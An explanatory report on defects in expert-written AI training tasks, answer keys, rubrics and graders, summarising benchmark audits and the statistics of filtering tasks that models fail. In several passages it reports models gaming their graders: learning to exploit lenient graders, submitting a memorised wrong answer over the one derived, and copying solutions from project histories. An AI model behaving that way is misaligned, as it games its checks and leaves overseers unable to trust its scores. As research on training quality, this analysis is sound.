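# Quality control over human experts who write AI training tasks and rubrics

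## What do experts write, and what can be wrong with it?

Companies that develop large language models pay doctors, lawyers, physicists, programmers and other professionals to write exercises for the models. A model attempts each exercise many times, a grader scores every attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, is vulnerable to wrong scores. If an expert makes a mistake in an exercise, the model learns from it as readily as from the correct parts. Quality control means preventing such mistakes or catching them before training starts.

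The field has no settled vocabulary, so this report defines a few terms. A task consists of a prompt, any files or software it needs, and a grader that scores the model's attempt. The environment is the software the model works in and the actions it can take there, such as running code or searching documents. Some graders are programs that compare the model's final answer with a reference answer, called the answer key, and others run tests on the model's code. When a task has no single right answer, a second model or a person grades the attempt using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. The author is the expert who writes the task, its answer key or its rubric.

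### How a model learns from a task

Most of the published work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, which compares a model's attempts at one task with each other. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, give the central formula. Leaving out a small constant, attempt *i* with score *r* receives the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

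Suppose a model makes eight attempts and the grader accepts two. The mean score is 0.25, each accepted attempt gets a weight of about +1.73, and each rejected one gets about −0.58. The software then makes the choices behind the accepted attempts more likely and those behind the rejected attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so buyers care about a task's pass rate, the share of attempts the grader accepts. Rubrics give finer scores than pass or fail, so an attempt can earn credit for being partly right.

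### One task from prompt to delivery

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer orders 500 tasks from a data company to make its model better at handling commercial contracts. A project manager at the data company writes the instructions, sets the deadlines and assigns one task to a lawyer who has spent ten years negotiating software agreements.

The lawyer writes a prompt. The user works for a hospital that is about to buy scheduling software; the attached file is the vendor's draft agreement; the model should name the terms that expose the hospital most and propose better wording. She also writes the draft agreement, with a trap in it. Clause 9 promises to compensate the hospital for any leak of patient data, but clause 12 caps everything the vendor can owe, clause 9 included, at three months' fees. A careless reader will praise clause 9 and miss that it is worth very little. She then writes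 a reference response, the memo she would send a client herself, and works from it to a rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that the cap in clause 12 limits the compensation in clause 9 | +8 |
| Proposes wording that lifts or raises the cap for data leaks | +5 |
| Mentions that the agreement renews automatically without 90 days' notice | +3 |
| Fits on two pages | +1 |
| Cites a clause that the draft does not contain | −6 |

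A two-page memo that catches the cap and fixes it but overlooks the renewal scores 14 of a possible 17. Real legal rubrics are much the same. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, experts give each criterion between −10 and 10 points and add up the points for the criteria a response meets. The number of criteria varies a good deal. *JudgmentBench* (2026) has 6 for redrafting an indemnification clause in a client's favour and 24 for weighing objections to an opponent's document requests.

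Before handing the task in, the lawyer checks that the grading model applies her criteria as she does. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how task writers do this at the data company Surge AI. The writer grades a reference response by hand and compares the result with the model's verdict. She then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the model's verdict changes too.

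A second lawyer, the reviewer, then checks the prompt, the file and the rubric. He might think the renewal clause deserves more than 3 points. If he and the author cannot agree, a senior lawyer decides, which is called adjudication. A stricter company would also ask for a blind solve, in which another expert attempts the task without seeing the author's answer. The project manager then delivers the accepted tasks, and the developer may run its own models on them, or audit a sample, before training begins. Surge AI's published workflow has the same order: prompt and reference response, rubric, review by a second expert, and adjudication by a senior one. It also includes a pilot run against a leading model to set the difficulty.

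### The production chain

A lawyer who writes training tasks may never learn which developer ordered them. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* excerpts the account of a worker called Katya, who joined hundreds of people writing prompts, ideal responses and checklists of criteria. Nobody told her whose AI the work was for. A writer in her position can't ask the developer what purpose a good answer should serve. She has to rely on the project manager's instructions, and anything vague or mistaken in them carries over into all the work written under them.

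Mercor, a San Francisco data company, places tens of thousands of experts on part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Mercor recruits for both writing and checking in a single job listing, *Rubrics Writer / Auditor*, so authors and checkers can come from the same pool. Developers also build tasks in-house, specialised start-ups sell environments, and software companies sometimes help build environments around their own products.

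*An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, is the best general account of this trade. It was published in early 2026 in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They consulted 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI labs and the leading developers, nine on calls and nine by text or email. Four others only checked claims. The post quotes its interviewees anonymously and seldom reports how many of them held a view, so it is better evidence of what insiders worry about than of how many share each worry. Some of the 18 sell environments, which gives them a commercial reason to say quality is scarce.

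Their main operational finding is that it is hard to produce more tasks without losing quality, because managing people and checking their work is difficult. One founder said that "finding the experts isn't that hard" but that managing them and controlling quality is. Another founder admitted that the same difficulty limits the company's revenue. A researcher at one of the newer labs asked how anyone makes sure that contractors are not having a language model do the writing. The same researcher said that people able to oversee the work are hard to find, so the shortage may be of supervisors rather than experts.

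The interviewees most consistently said that a good task resists reward hacking, meaning that a model should not be able to score well without doing the work. They also wanted tasks to vary in difficulty, and several set a minimum success rate of roughly one in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that no attempt passes might be very hard or broken, and one founder would accept such a task only after a successful blind solve.

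### Kinds of defect

A defect is a fault in the prompt, answer key, rubric or grader that can make a good response score badly or a bad one score well. The contract task could have a defect in any of these four parts.

The prompt can leave out facts that the rubric depends on. If the lawyer forgets to mention that the user works for the hospital, a memo written for the vendor is a reasonable reply, but it scores almost nothing on her rubric. If she doesn't say which country's law governs the agreement, some questions about what a cap can lawfully exclude have no definite answer, though her rubric may assume one.

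Answer keys can be wrong. Anthropic published an example from real training in the system card released with its model Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). The correct answer to a geometry problem about the area of a triangle was 24 square centimetres, but a wrong label rewarded the model for answering 48. The model repeatedly derived 24 but still submitted 48, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity supported the view that it had memorised the wrong answer. Anthropic doesn't say in the card whether a person or a program produced the label.

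Rubrics fail in more ways, because they contain more decisions. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, sorted the failures into nine kinds after experts criticised 85 rubrics. The plainest is omission, as when a prompt asks for a 200-word email with a subject line but the rubric scores only tone and grammar. Bad weighting can do as much damage. In one of their examples, a rubric for a decision memo gives 15 of its 16 points for the filename, an error figure and clear headings, and only one for recommending the right decision, so a memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 94%. Other rubrics require things that nobody asked for, such as academic citations in a haiku, or reward quantity, such as ten pros and ten cons with no check on relevance. A criterion can also be sound but useless to a grader, such as "Totals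 are correct" for 30 invoices when the grader doesn't have the correct totals. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies a version of the same scheme to medical benchmarks and adds a category for rubrics that give good and mediocre answers nearly the same score.

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that a careful reader often cannot see these faults just by reading the text. In its invented example, a user asks for a Total column on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric looks complete, since it checks that the column exists, that the sums are right and that no other sheet has changed. Its two gaps show up only in attempts at the task. The rubric gives the same score to an attempt that writes live formulas and one that pastes in fixed numbers, which won't update when the data changes. It also doesn't specify whether restyling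 a header on another sheet, as a third attempt does, counts as a change.

Aich and colleagues are more optimistic about finding defects from the rubric alone. They planted known defects in 60 expert-written rubrics, and a classifier that used measurements of the text identified the type of defect 75% of the time, compared with 57% for a leading model asked directly. But the classifier relied on the difference between the damaged rubric and its clean original, which the reviewer of a new task doesn't have. Hasanbeig and colleagues' argument is stronger, particularly for omissions.

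Last, the grader may misjudge an answer that everyone else would accept. Gupta and Joshi's simplest example is a program that compares text and treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In the contract task, the grader could mark "ninety days" wrong because the key is "90 days". Models that apply rubrics make odder mistakes. One of Surge AI's criteria required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grading model flagged the words "his heart" until the author specified what kind of alliteration she meant.

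### Which way a defect pushes

Some defects lower the scores of good responses, and others raise the scores of bad ones. If the lawyer made the two-page limit a condition of passing, an excellent three-page memo would fail. If she left out the criterion about the cap, a memo that praised clause 9 could score well. A wrong answer key does both, since it rejects the correct answer, 24, and accepts the incorrect one, 48.

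Two of the eight attempts described earlier were correct. If the grader wrongly rejects one of them, its weight drops from +1.73 to about −0.38, and training pushes the model away from correct work. If the grader accepts both correct attempts and one wrong one, all three get a weight of about +1.29, and training reinforces the wrong attempt as strongly as the correct ones.

The effect of the errors over many tasks depends on whether they have a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if, among equally correct responses, it is just as likely whatever the question or the wording of the response, and systematic if it depends on either. Random errors shrink the average gap in score between good and bad responses. If a grader accepts a share ρ⁺ of bad responses and rejects a share ρ⁻ of good ones, the gap falls from 1 to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.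 With 10% of bad responses accepted and 20% of good ones rejected, the gap is 0.7, so good responses still score higher on average.

A model can learn to avoid some systematic grading errors and to exploit others. If a grader rejects correct answers in one format, the model can stop using that format and still earn reward for correct work. But if a grader accepts anything that contains a certain word or layout, the model can learn to include it every time. All attempts then score alike, so correct answers earn no more than wrong ones. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning, while wrongful acceptances could stall it or ruin the model.

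The harm from human authors' mistakes therefore depends largely on whether they share them. A wrong answer key for a question about one triangle is systematic by the strict definition, because the error depends on the question, but it teaches only one wrong answer about one triangle. If the project manager's instructions told every lawyer on the contract project to give a point for each risk listed, all 500 rubrics would reward padding, and a model could learn to pad everywhere. A count of defective tasks gives the wrong key the same weight as any one of those 500 rubrics.

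### Why the evidence comes from benchmarks

Developers and data companies keep most training tasks private, so outsiders cannot count the defects in them. The nearest substitutes are benchmarks, the public test sets that researchers use to compare models, which closely resemble training tasks. Barber and Denain report that buyers use the same environments and tasks for both training and benchmarking, though one start-up employee estimated that requests for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor says its expert teams build both. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, an engineer at an environment builder says that evaluations, benchmarks and training environments are all ways to measure how well a model performs a task. The strongest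 evidence comes from Surge AI's own data, where one expert workflow produced both a public benchmark of 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria and a separate training set of 1,000 prompts.

Public benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for private training tasks. Anyone can inspect a public benchmark, and critics have a reason to, whereas people outside the supply chain that produced a private training task may never see it. This suggests that more defects survive in training sets. But a developer that watches its model train on a task sees thousands of attempts, and may notice faults that no reader of a benchmark would. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is larger.

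Graders also see different responses in training than on a benchmark. Almost all the error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected come from fixed sets of responses, but a model's responses keep changing during training. In one study they cite, a grading model without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A grader that is accurate on a benchmark's stored answers may therefore be much less accurate by the end of a training run.

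## How often are expert-written tasks wrong?

Several teams have audited Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 questions, and their estimates of the share that is wrong range from 15% to more than 40%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each team counted as wrong and which questions it checked. These choices affect every defect rate (the share of tasks with a defect), so the figures below make sense only alongside the methods that produced them.

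### Humanity's Last Exam

Nearly 1,000 experts wrote HLE's questions, on subjects from quantum mechanics to Biblical Hebrew. Each question is multiple choice or has a short answer, so a model can grade responses against an answer key. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, offered prizes and accepted only questions that leading models of the time got wrong.

In July 2025, Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. They found that published literature contradicted the answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions in those two subjects.

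The organisers replied in an appendix to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which reports what they call an expert disagreement rate. Reviewers from leading American research universities checked samples of the questions, and the writer of any disputed question could answer the objection. A first sample of 300 showed which kinds of question tended to be imprecise, such as open-ended ones and ones that depended on rounded numbers. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the set, then drew a second sample of 300, which gave a rate of 15.4%, with a margin of about four points either way.

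The organisers separately checked the biology, chemistry and health questions and counted about 18% as wrong. The share rises to 25% if a question counts as wrong whenever a single reviewer disagrees with it, which the organisers say is close to how FutureHouse counted. So the counting rule explains roughly two thirds of the gap between FutureHouse's 29% and the organisers' 18%. The remaining four points could be due to chance or the slightly different set of subjects.

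It isn't obvious which rule is better. Phan and colleagues describe cases in which one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the author's answer. If one dissenter were enough to count a question as wrong, those questions would have been misjudged. But an author defending a question has a prize and a co-authorship at stake, and may argue harder than the reviewer. The organisers also note that some questions rest on contributors' own unpublished experiments, which a literature search can't confirm. This defence is fair when the literature doesn't mention the answer, but weaker when the literature contradicts it.

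Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models, and they recruited two outside teams of experts, mostly people with master's degrees or doctorates in the relevant subjects. In the first stage, outside reviewers separately judged each question, its answer and the question writer's explanation. Several leading models then attempted each question eight times, and the team compared the models' answers with the key to flag suspect questions. In-house experts made the decision, passing a question only if the prompt and answer both looked sound and they saw no serious ambiguity. Only 668 questions (27%) passed.

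In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable, keeping what each question was meant to test. In-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them, which produced 1,143 repaired questions (46%). The other 689 (28%) stayed uncertain because the experts still disagreed or because resolving them required an outside authority or knowledge the reviewers lacked.

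Not all of the 1,143 repaired HLE questions had wrong answers, because the team also repaired explanations, which don't affect a model's score. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many repairs could affect scores. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose by 38.0 points on text-only questions whose prompt or answer changed, and by 9.95 points over the whole text-only set. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the set. The same division gives 26% with the scores of four other models, and 24% and 29% with those of the remaining two.

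That 26% could be too high because some repairs only fixed notation, and a careful reader might have guessed the meaning anyway. In computer science, 95% of the defects in prompts were of this kind. The figure could also be too low because it leaves out any errors among the uncertain questions. Answer defects were usually incorrect answers, which accounted for about 70% of them in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

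It can be hard to tell whether the original answer or the correction is right. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text, which the main model accepts or rejects. One HLE question asked how often the main model would accept a draft if the same model played both parts. The original answer was less than 100%, because the two roles run slightly different calculations on the chip and rounding makes their outputs differ. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, the rate the algorithm's formula gives. An engineer who had measured the rate might well defend the original answer. Perhaps the real defect is that the question could mean either the theoretical rate or the measured one.

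The audits also set different burdens of proof. The organisers treated a question as sound unless an objection survived the author's reply, whereas Zhai and colleagues required positive evidence that it was sound, arguing that a bad question distorts results while losing a good one only makes the benchmark smaller. A developer with tasks to spare could reason the same way, but one who has paid a surgeon for each task will be slower to discard the doubtful ones.

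HLE is unusual mainly for the attention it has had. In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller described label errors in standard machine learning test sets as pervasive. Gema and colleagues later re-annotated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was a standard test before HLE, to make MMLU-Redux. Vendrow and colleagues made cleaned-up versions of older tests, called the Platinum benchmarks. A few wrong answer keys make little difference while models score 50%, but they can account for most of the remaining failures once models score 95%. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit called ABA that flagged over a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks, though these are only suspected problems.

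### Physics

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six benchmarks by physics faculty and graduate researchers, most of them at Yale. The team wanted to know why models struggled on the benchmarks when physicists reported strong results from them in their own work. Experts wrote original questions for three of the benchmarks: the physics part of HLE, CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (most frontier areas of physics). The other three draw mainly on existing exercises and exams.

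The reviewers sorted errors into three kinds. In a benchmark error, the question or its reference answer is defective, for example because the question omits an assumption needed to determine the answer. In a grader error, both are sound but the grader rejects a correct response. The remaining errors are the model's own wrong answers. The table shows scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over four attempts, except for the first CritPt figure, which is averaged over five.

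| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics (expert-written) | 98 that the model failed, of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark (expert-written) | all 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt (expert-written) | 56 of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% → 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 56 that the model failed, of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
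| PRISM-Physics | 74 that the model failed, of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 that the model failed, of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |

The audits found 194 benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and 19 model errors, or 308 in all. These totals combine two kinds of audit, so the 63% share of benchmark errors can't be read as the share of questions that were defective. In four benchmarks, reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt (up to five attempts for HLE and PHYBench, one for the other two). In CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them. In the four audits of failures, model errors caused only 12 of the 250 failures.

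Reviewing only failures raises the apparent defect rate, and a better model raises it further. If a share *d* of the tasks is defective, the model always fails those, and it solves a share *a* of the sound ones, then the defective share of its failures is

d / (d + (1 − d)(1 − a)).

If 10% of tasks are defective, and a model fails all of those and half of the sound ones, 18% of its failures will be on defective tasks. If it fails only 10% of the sound ones, the share rises to 53%, even though the tasks are the same. The share of defective questions among GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in HLE physics, 86 of 98 (88%), therefore depends heavily on how strong the model is.

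Still, even if every question that the model solved was perfect, those 86 questions are 43% of all 202 text-only physics questions in HLE. This is far above the organisers' 15.4% for the whole benchmark, but it should be treated with some caution. The reviewers of these failures were doctoral students, and they saw the model's response and an AI-generated preliminary review along with each question, which could have biased them towards the model's answer. Of the 84 HLE questions that two people reviewed, 24 received different labels, and a third review decided those. Even if all 24 were wrongly counted among the 86, there would still be 62 defective questions, or 31% of the 202.

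The experts in Zhai and colleagues' study found physics much harder to judge. When they did not pass a physics question in the first stage, they marked its prompt as uncertain about two thirds of the time. Ansari's team may have been more willing to call an unstated assumption a defect.

For HLE, the corrected score is weak evidence that the deleted questions were wrong, because deleting them would have raised the score to around 80% even if they had been sound but very hard. The team deleted 86 questions, nearly all of which GPT-5.6 Sol could be expected to fail again. Its original score of 47.3% on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers, which is 82% of the remaining 116.

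CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence. The team repaired 29 of its 30 defective questions and dropped only one, so the scores before and after cover almost the same questions, and the grader did not change. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 26 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 53.5% to 85.2%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 50.5% to 78.1%. The team also asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, which makes it harder to accept a plausible mistake. Each question had only one reviewer, who could use AI tools, so a few of the new answers may contain the same errors that models make, but it would take many such errors to account for 30 defects in 50 questions.

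Many of the defects were small omissions. One CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a standard model of a magnetic material but omits the formula for the energy. Physicists use two conventions for the quantities in that formula, and the results differ by a factor of four, so an AI model can reason correctly and still not match the reference answer. In an HLE question about the apparent angles between stars, the author had the correct algebraic expression but made an arithmetic error in the last line.

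CritPt's official answers are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these answers on the 56 questions with their original wording, compared with 32.3% on all 70 in the official test. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from evaluation rather than from the questions. An outsider can't tell whether the official answers are wrong, the official grader is too strict, or the reviewers made mistakes. Some independent support comes from Anthropic, which had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements. Its model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version.

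Many grader errors occurred in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade by fixed rules. On one PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The grader gave it zero, although the reference answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity. A data company could write flawless questions and still deliver bad rewards if it paired them with a grader like this.

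### Code

Coding tasks are usually graded with tests, but the tests in the best-known coding benchmarks were not written for that purpose. Each SWE-bench task pairs a reported problem from an open-source project with the tests that the project's engineers wrote for their own fix. A model sees the report but not the tests. In 2024 OpenAI had each of 1,699 such tasks reviewed independently by three software engineers, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

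OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these vetted tasks, which the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked any problem they raised. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One task, for example, failed any solution that lacked a function named `get_annotation`. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One bug report described a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

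By the arithmetic given earlier, 59.4% must overstate the rate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and three experts had already looked at each of them. The 16% is a minimum because the other 362 tasks did not get the same review.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the prompts, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers gave overly weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's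 tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The 445 unflagged tasks were not reviewed further, so the true rate could be higher.

A benchmark can also leak its answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

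SciCode is closer to commissioned work. Its problems come from real research in physics, chemistry, biology and other fields, and each one splits into steps that a model must program in order. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited all 65 test problems after the best models of 2026 all solved around 60% of steps. A reviewer worked out each target answer from scratch, and a second pass tried to refute every defect the first had found. The audit found 263 defects, 192 of which made the tests reject correct solutions. One problem could not be repaired. Of the other 64, 58 (91%) had at least one of those 192 defects.

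By the team's count, recognising 150 of the 192 defects took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics. In the largest group of scientific defects, 77 of them, the prompt left a convention open, such as a choice of sign, and the answer assumed one without saying so. Another 33 were wrong reference answers. In 22 cases the test depended on a particular sequence of random numbers, so a correct simulation that drew different ones would fail.

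The error rate also depends on the unit being counted. Defects that reject correct work affected 54% of SciCode's steps but 91% of its problems, because a problem with several steps has several chances to go wrong. Likewise, if each of a rubric's 20 criteria has an independent 5% chance of being faulty, the rubric has a 64% chance of containing at least one fault. SciCode's defects lowered scores on whole problems more than scores on steps, because a problem counts as solved only if every step passes. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 23.4% to 92.2% on whole problems and from 58.2% to 98.3% on steps.

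All the reviewers were authors of the paper, so nobody outside the team has confirmed the count. The corrected prompts also contain more information than the originals, which is another possible objection, but that information mostly settles choices a solver could otherwise only guess. In the four models the team examined closely, all 164 newly passed steps traced back to a documented correction.

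Only eight of the 262 defects the team corrected were tests that passed incorrect work. That is roughly what one would expect from an audit meant to explain low scores, because wrongly accepted answers don't appear among the failures. The Yale team and OpenAI's first audit also started mainly from failures, so they had the same limitation. This matters for training, where Egashira and colleagues found that wrongful acceptances are the more harmful type of error.

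### Training sets

Few defect rates have been published for real training sets, and no developer or data company seems to have released one for tasks it commissioned from experts. The best available figure is for SWE-Gym, an open training set that takes its tasks from software projects the way SWE-bench does.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, judged 2,001 tasks and counted 1,091 of them, or 55%, as defective because their hidden tests rejected a fix that at least one of two AI models rated reasonable. The models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, came from different companies and first compared every check in the tests with the problem report. If either model flagged a check as possibly rejecting good work, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the report but differed on the suspect detail, and ran the tests on it. Both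 models rated 963 of the tasks defective, so a stricter count gives 48%.

The verdicts come from models, but two authors reviewed some of them blind. For 33 of 45 suspect checks, both agreed that the report left the matter open. Among 30 checks the models had not flagged, one author objected to three and the other to one. A second review of 79 tasks the audit had cleared found two defects. So the 55% may be somewhat high, but it is unlikely to be badly wrong.

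As in the benchmark audits, defects are more common in the tasks that models fail. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. But the defective tasks that the model never solved do little harm in training, because almost all attempts at them score zero and the model learns almost nothing from them. They supplied under 1% of the groups of attempts from which the model could learn, while defective tasks that it sometimes solved supplied about 20%.

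This may be why removing the never-solved tasks did not improve scores on average, while training on audited tasks did. With the number and difficulty of tasks held equal, models trained on the audited set scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks. That result comes from one small model with three runs per set, and scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for wrongful acceptances in their audited set, whose tasks had already survived an audit for wrongful rejections. They collected 1,854 different fixes that had passed the tests and found that 26% were wrong, meaning they broke something that had worked before. They could not decide about another 37%. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes made no detectable difference to later scores, but the benchmarks behind those scores also have weak tests, so they might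 not show an improvement.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) checked a much smaller sample by hand, 20 environments from a collection for testing agents, and found a wrong expected value in one. Six of the 20 had a fault if unclear format requirements, such as an unstated rule about spacing, are also counted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. The paper also tested the reference solution in nine environments that every agent had failed, and it passed in all nine. This shows that those tasks are possible, but not that a different correct solution would pass. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of SWE-Gym had the fault of rejecting such solutions.

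Applying these figures to commissioned training tasks takes judgement. SWE-Gym's 55% is probably too high for them, because nobody wrote its tests for grading. But specialists wrote CMT-Benchmark's 50 questions specifically to test models, and 30 were defective. A buyer who has not audited a batch of difficult expert-written tasks should probably expect a defect rate in the tens of percent.

In the table below, "at least" marks a minimum that assumes no defects among the items that the auditors did not review.

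| Audit | Items | What counted as a defect | Rate over all items | Rate over items that models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | HLE, text-only chemistry and biology | Published literature contradicts the answer | 29% ± 3.7 | – |
| Phan and colleagues | HLE, sample of 300 | Expert disagreement, with a reply from the author | 15.4% | – |
| Phan and colleagues | HLE, biology, chemistry and health | The same; or one dissenter is enough | 18%; 25% | – |
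| Zhai and colleagues | HLE, all 2,500 | Fault in question, answer or explanation | 46% repaired, 28% uncertain | – |
| Ansari and colleagues | HLE, text-only physics | Fault in question or answer | at least 43% (86 of 202) | 88% (86 of 98) |
| Ansari and colleagues | CMT-Benchmark | The same | 60% (30 of 50) | – |
| Ansari and colleagues | CritPt, 56 of 70 questions | Fault in question | 38% (21 of 56) | – |
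| OpenAI | SWE-bench Verified | Serious fault in tests or prompt | at least 16% (82 of 500) | 59% (82 of 138) |
| OpenAI | SWE-Bench Pro | Fault in tests or prompt | at least 27% (agents) or 34% (engineers) of 731 | – |
| Hu and colleagues | SciCode, 64 repairable problems | Rejects correct solutions | 91% (58 of 64) | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym (training set) | Tests reject a reasonable fix | 55% (1,091 of 2,001) | 74% (57 of 77 never solved, in a sample of 512) |
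| *ProbeAgent* | 20 environments | Wrong value or unclear format | 30% (6 of 20) | – |

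## Why does demanding tasks that models fail collect wrong answer keys?

One likely cause of such high defect rates is the model-failure filter, a rule that the buyer accepts a task only if current models fail it. The filter keeps out easy tasks with little effort, but it also favours tasks with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked as failing.

Buyers have good reasons to want hard tasks. A model learns nothing from a task it passes on every attempt, and a wasted task is expensive. Barber and Denain mostly heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and they cite an estimate by Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. One of their interviewees suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Rejecting tasks that models pass may also catch some cheating. If a contractor has a language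 model write both the question and the key, another model will often give the same answer, and the task will be rejected.

### The arithmetic

Suppose experts submit 1,000 tasks, of which 100 have wrong keys and the rest are sound. A model attempts each task once, and the data company keeps the tasks the model fails. If the model solves half of the sound tasks, the company keeps the other 450. The model will rarely give the same wrong answer as the author, so suppose it matches 2% of the wrong keys. The company then also keeps 98 tasks with wrong keys, which make up 18% of the 548 it accepts.

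More generally, let *w* be the share of submitted tasks with a wrong key, *a* the share of sound tasks that the model solves, and *m* the share of wrong keys that it matches. Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted tasks with a wrong key:

w(1 − m) / [w(1 − m) + (1 − w)(1 − a)].

This is the formula used earlier for audits of failed tasks, except that *m* allows for a model that sometimes matches a wrong key. With *w* at 10% and *m* at 2%, the results for 1,000 submissions are:

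| Sound tasks the model solves | Sound tasks accepted | Wrong keys accepted | Share of accepted tasks with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 98 | 11% |
| 50% | 450 | 98 | 18% |
| 80% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 95% | 45 | 98 | 69% |

The number of wrong keys is the same in every row, but the filter removes more of the sound tasks as the model improves. Each time the model halves its failure rate on sound tasks, the odds that an accepted task has a wrong key double. So a company that wrote its filter in 2024 and has since only swapped in newer models has a much worse filter than it started with, even if its authors are as careful as ever.

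A project manager won't know *a*, but does know what share of submissions the filter accepts. Since nearly all wrong keys pass the filter, the share of wrong keys among accepted tasks is roughly *w* divided by that acceptance rate. If the filter accepts one task in five, the error rate among accepted tasks is about five times the rate among all submissions.

The example holds task difficulty and the authors' error rate fixed, but both would probably change. Authors who face a better model will write harder tasks, so the model may never solve 95% of what they submit. But harder tasks are also harder for their authors to answer. If the authors got the solve rate down from 80% to 50% and their own error rate doubled to 20%, a third of the accepted tasks would have wrong keys, only slightly less than 35%. The 2% is also a guess. When an author makes a common mistake, models may make it too, and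 then the filter rejects the task, so the wrong keys that get through will mostly be slips peculiar to one author.

A better training algorithm may not make up for the errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested several on data that was 50% noisy. None consistently beat the standard algorithm, and all gave accuracy 3.1% to 7.3% lower than training on clean data. The example reaches that noise level when the model solves about 89% of sound tasks.

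### The filter in Humanity's Last Exam

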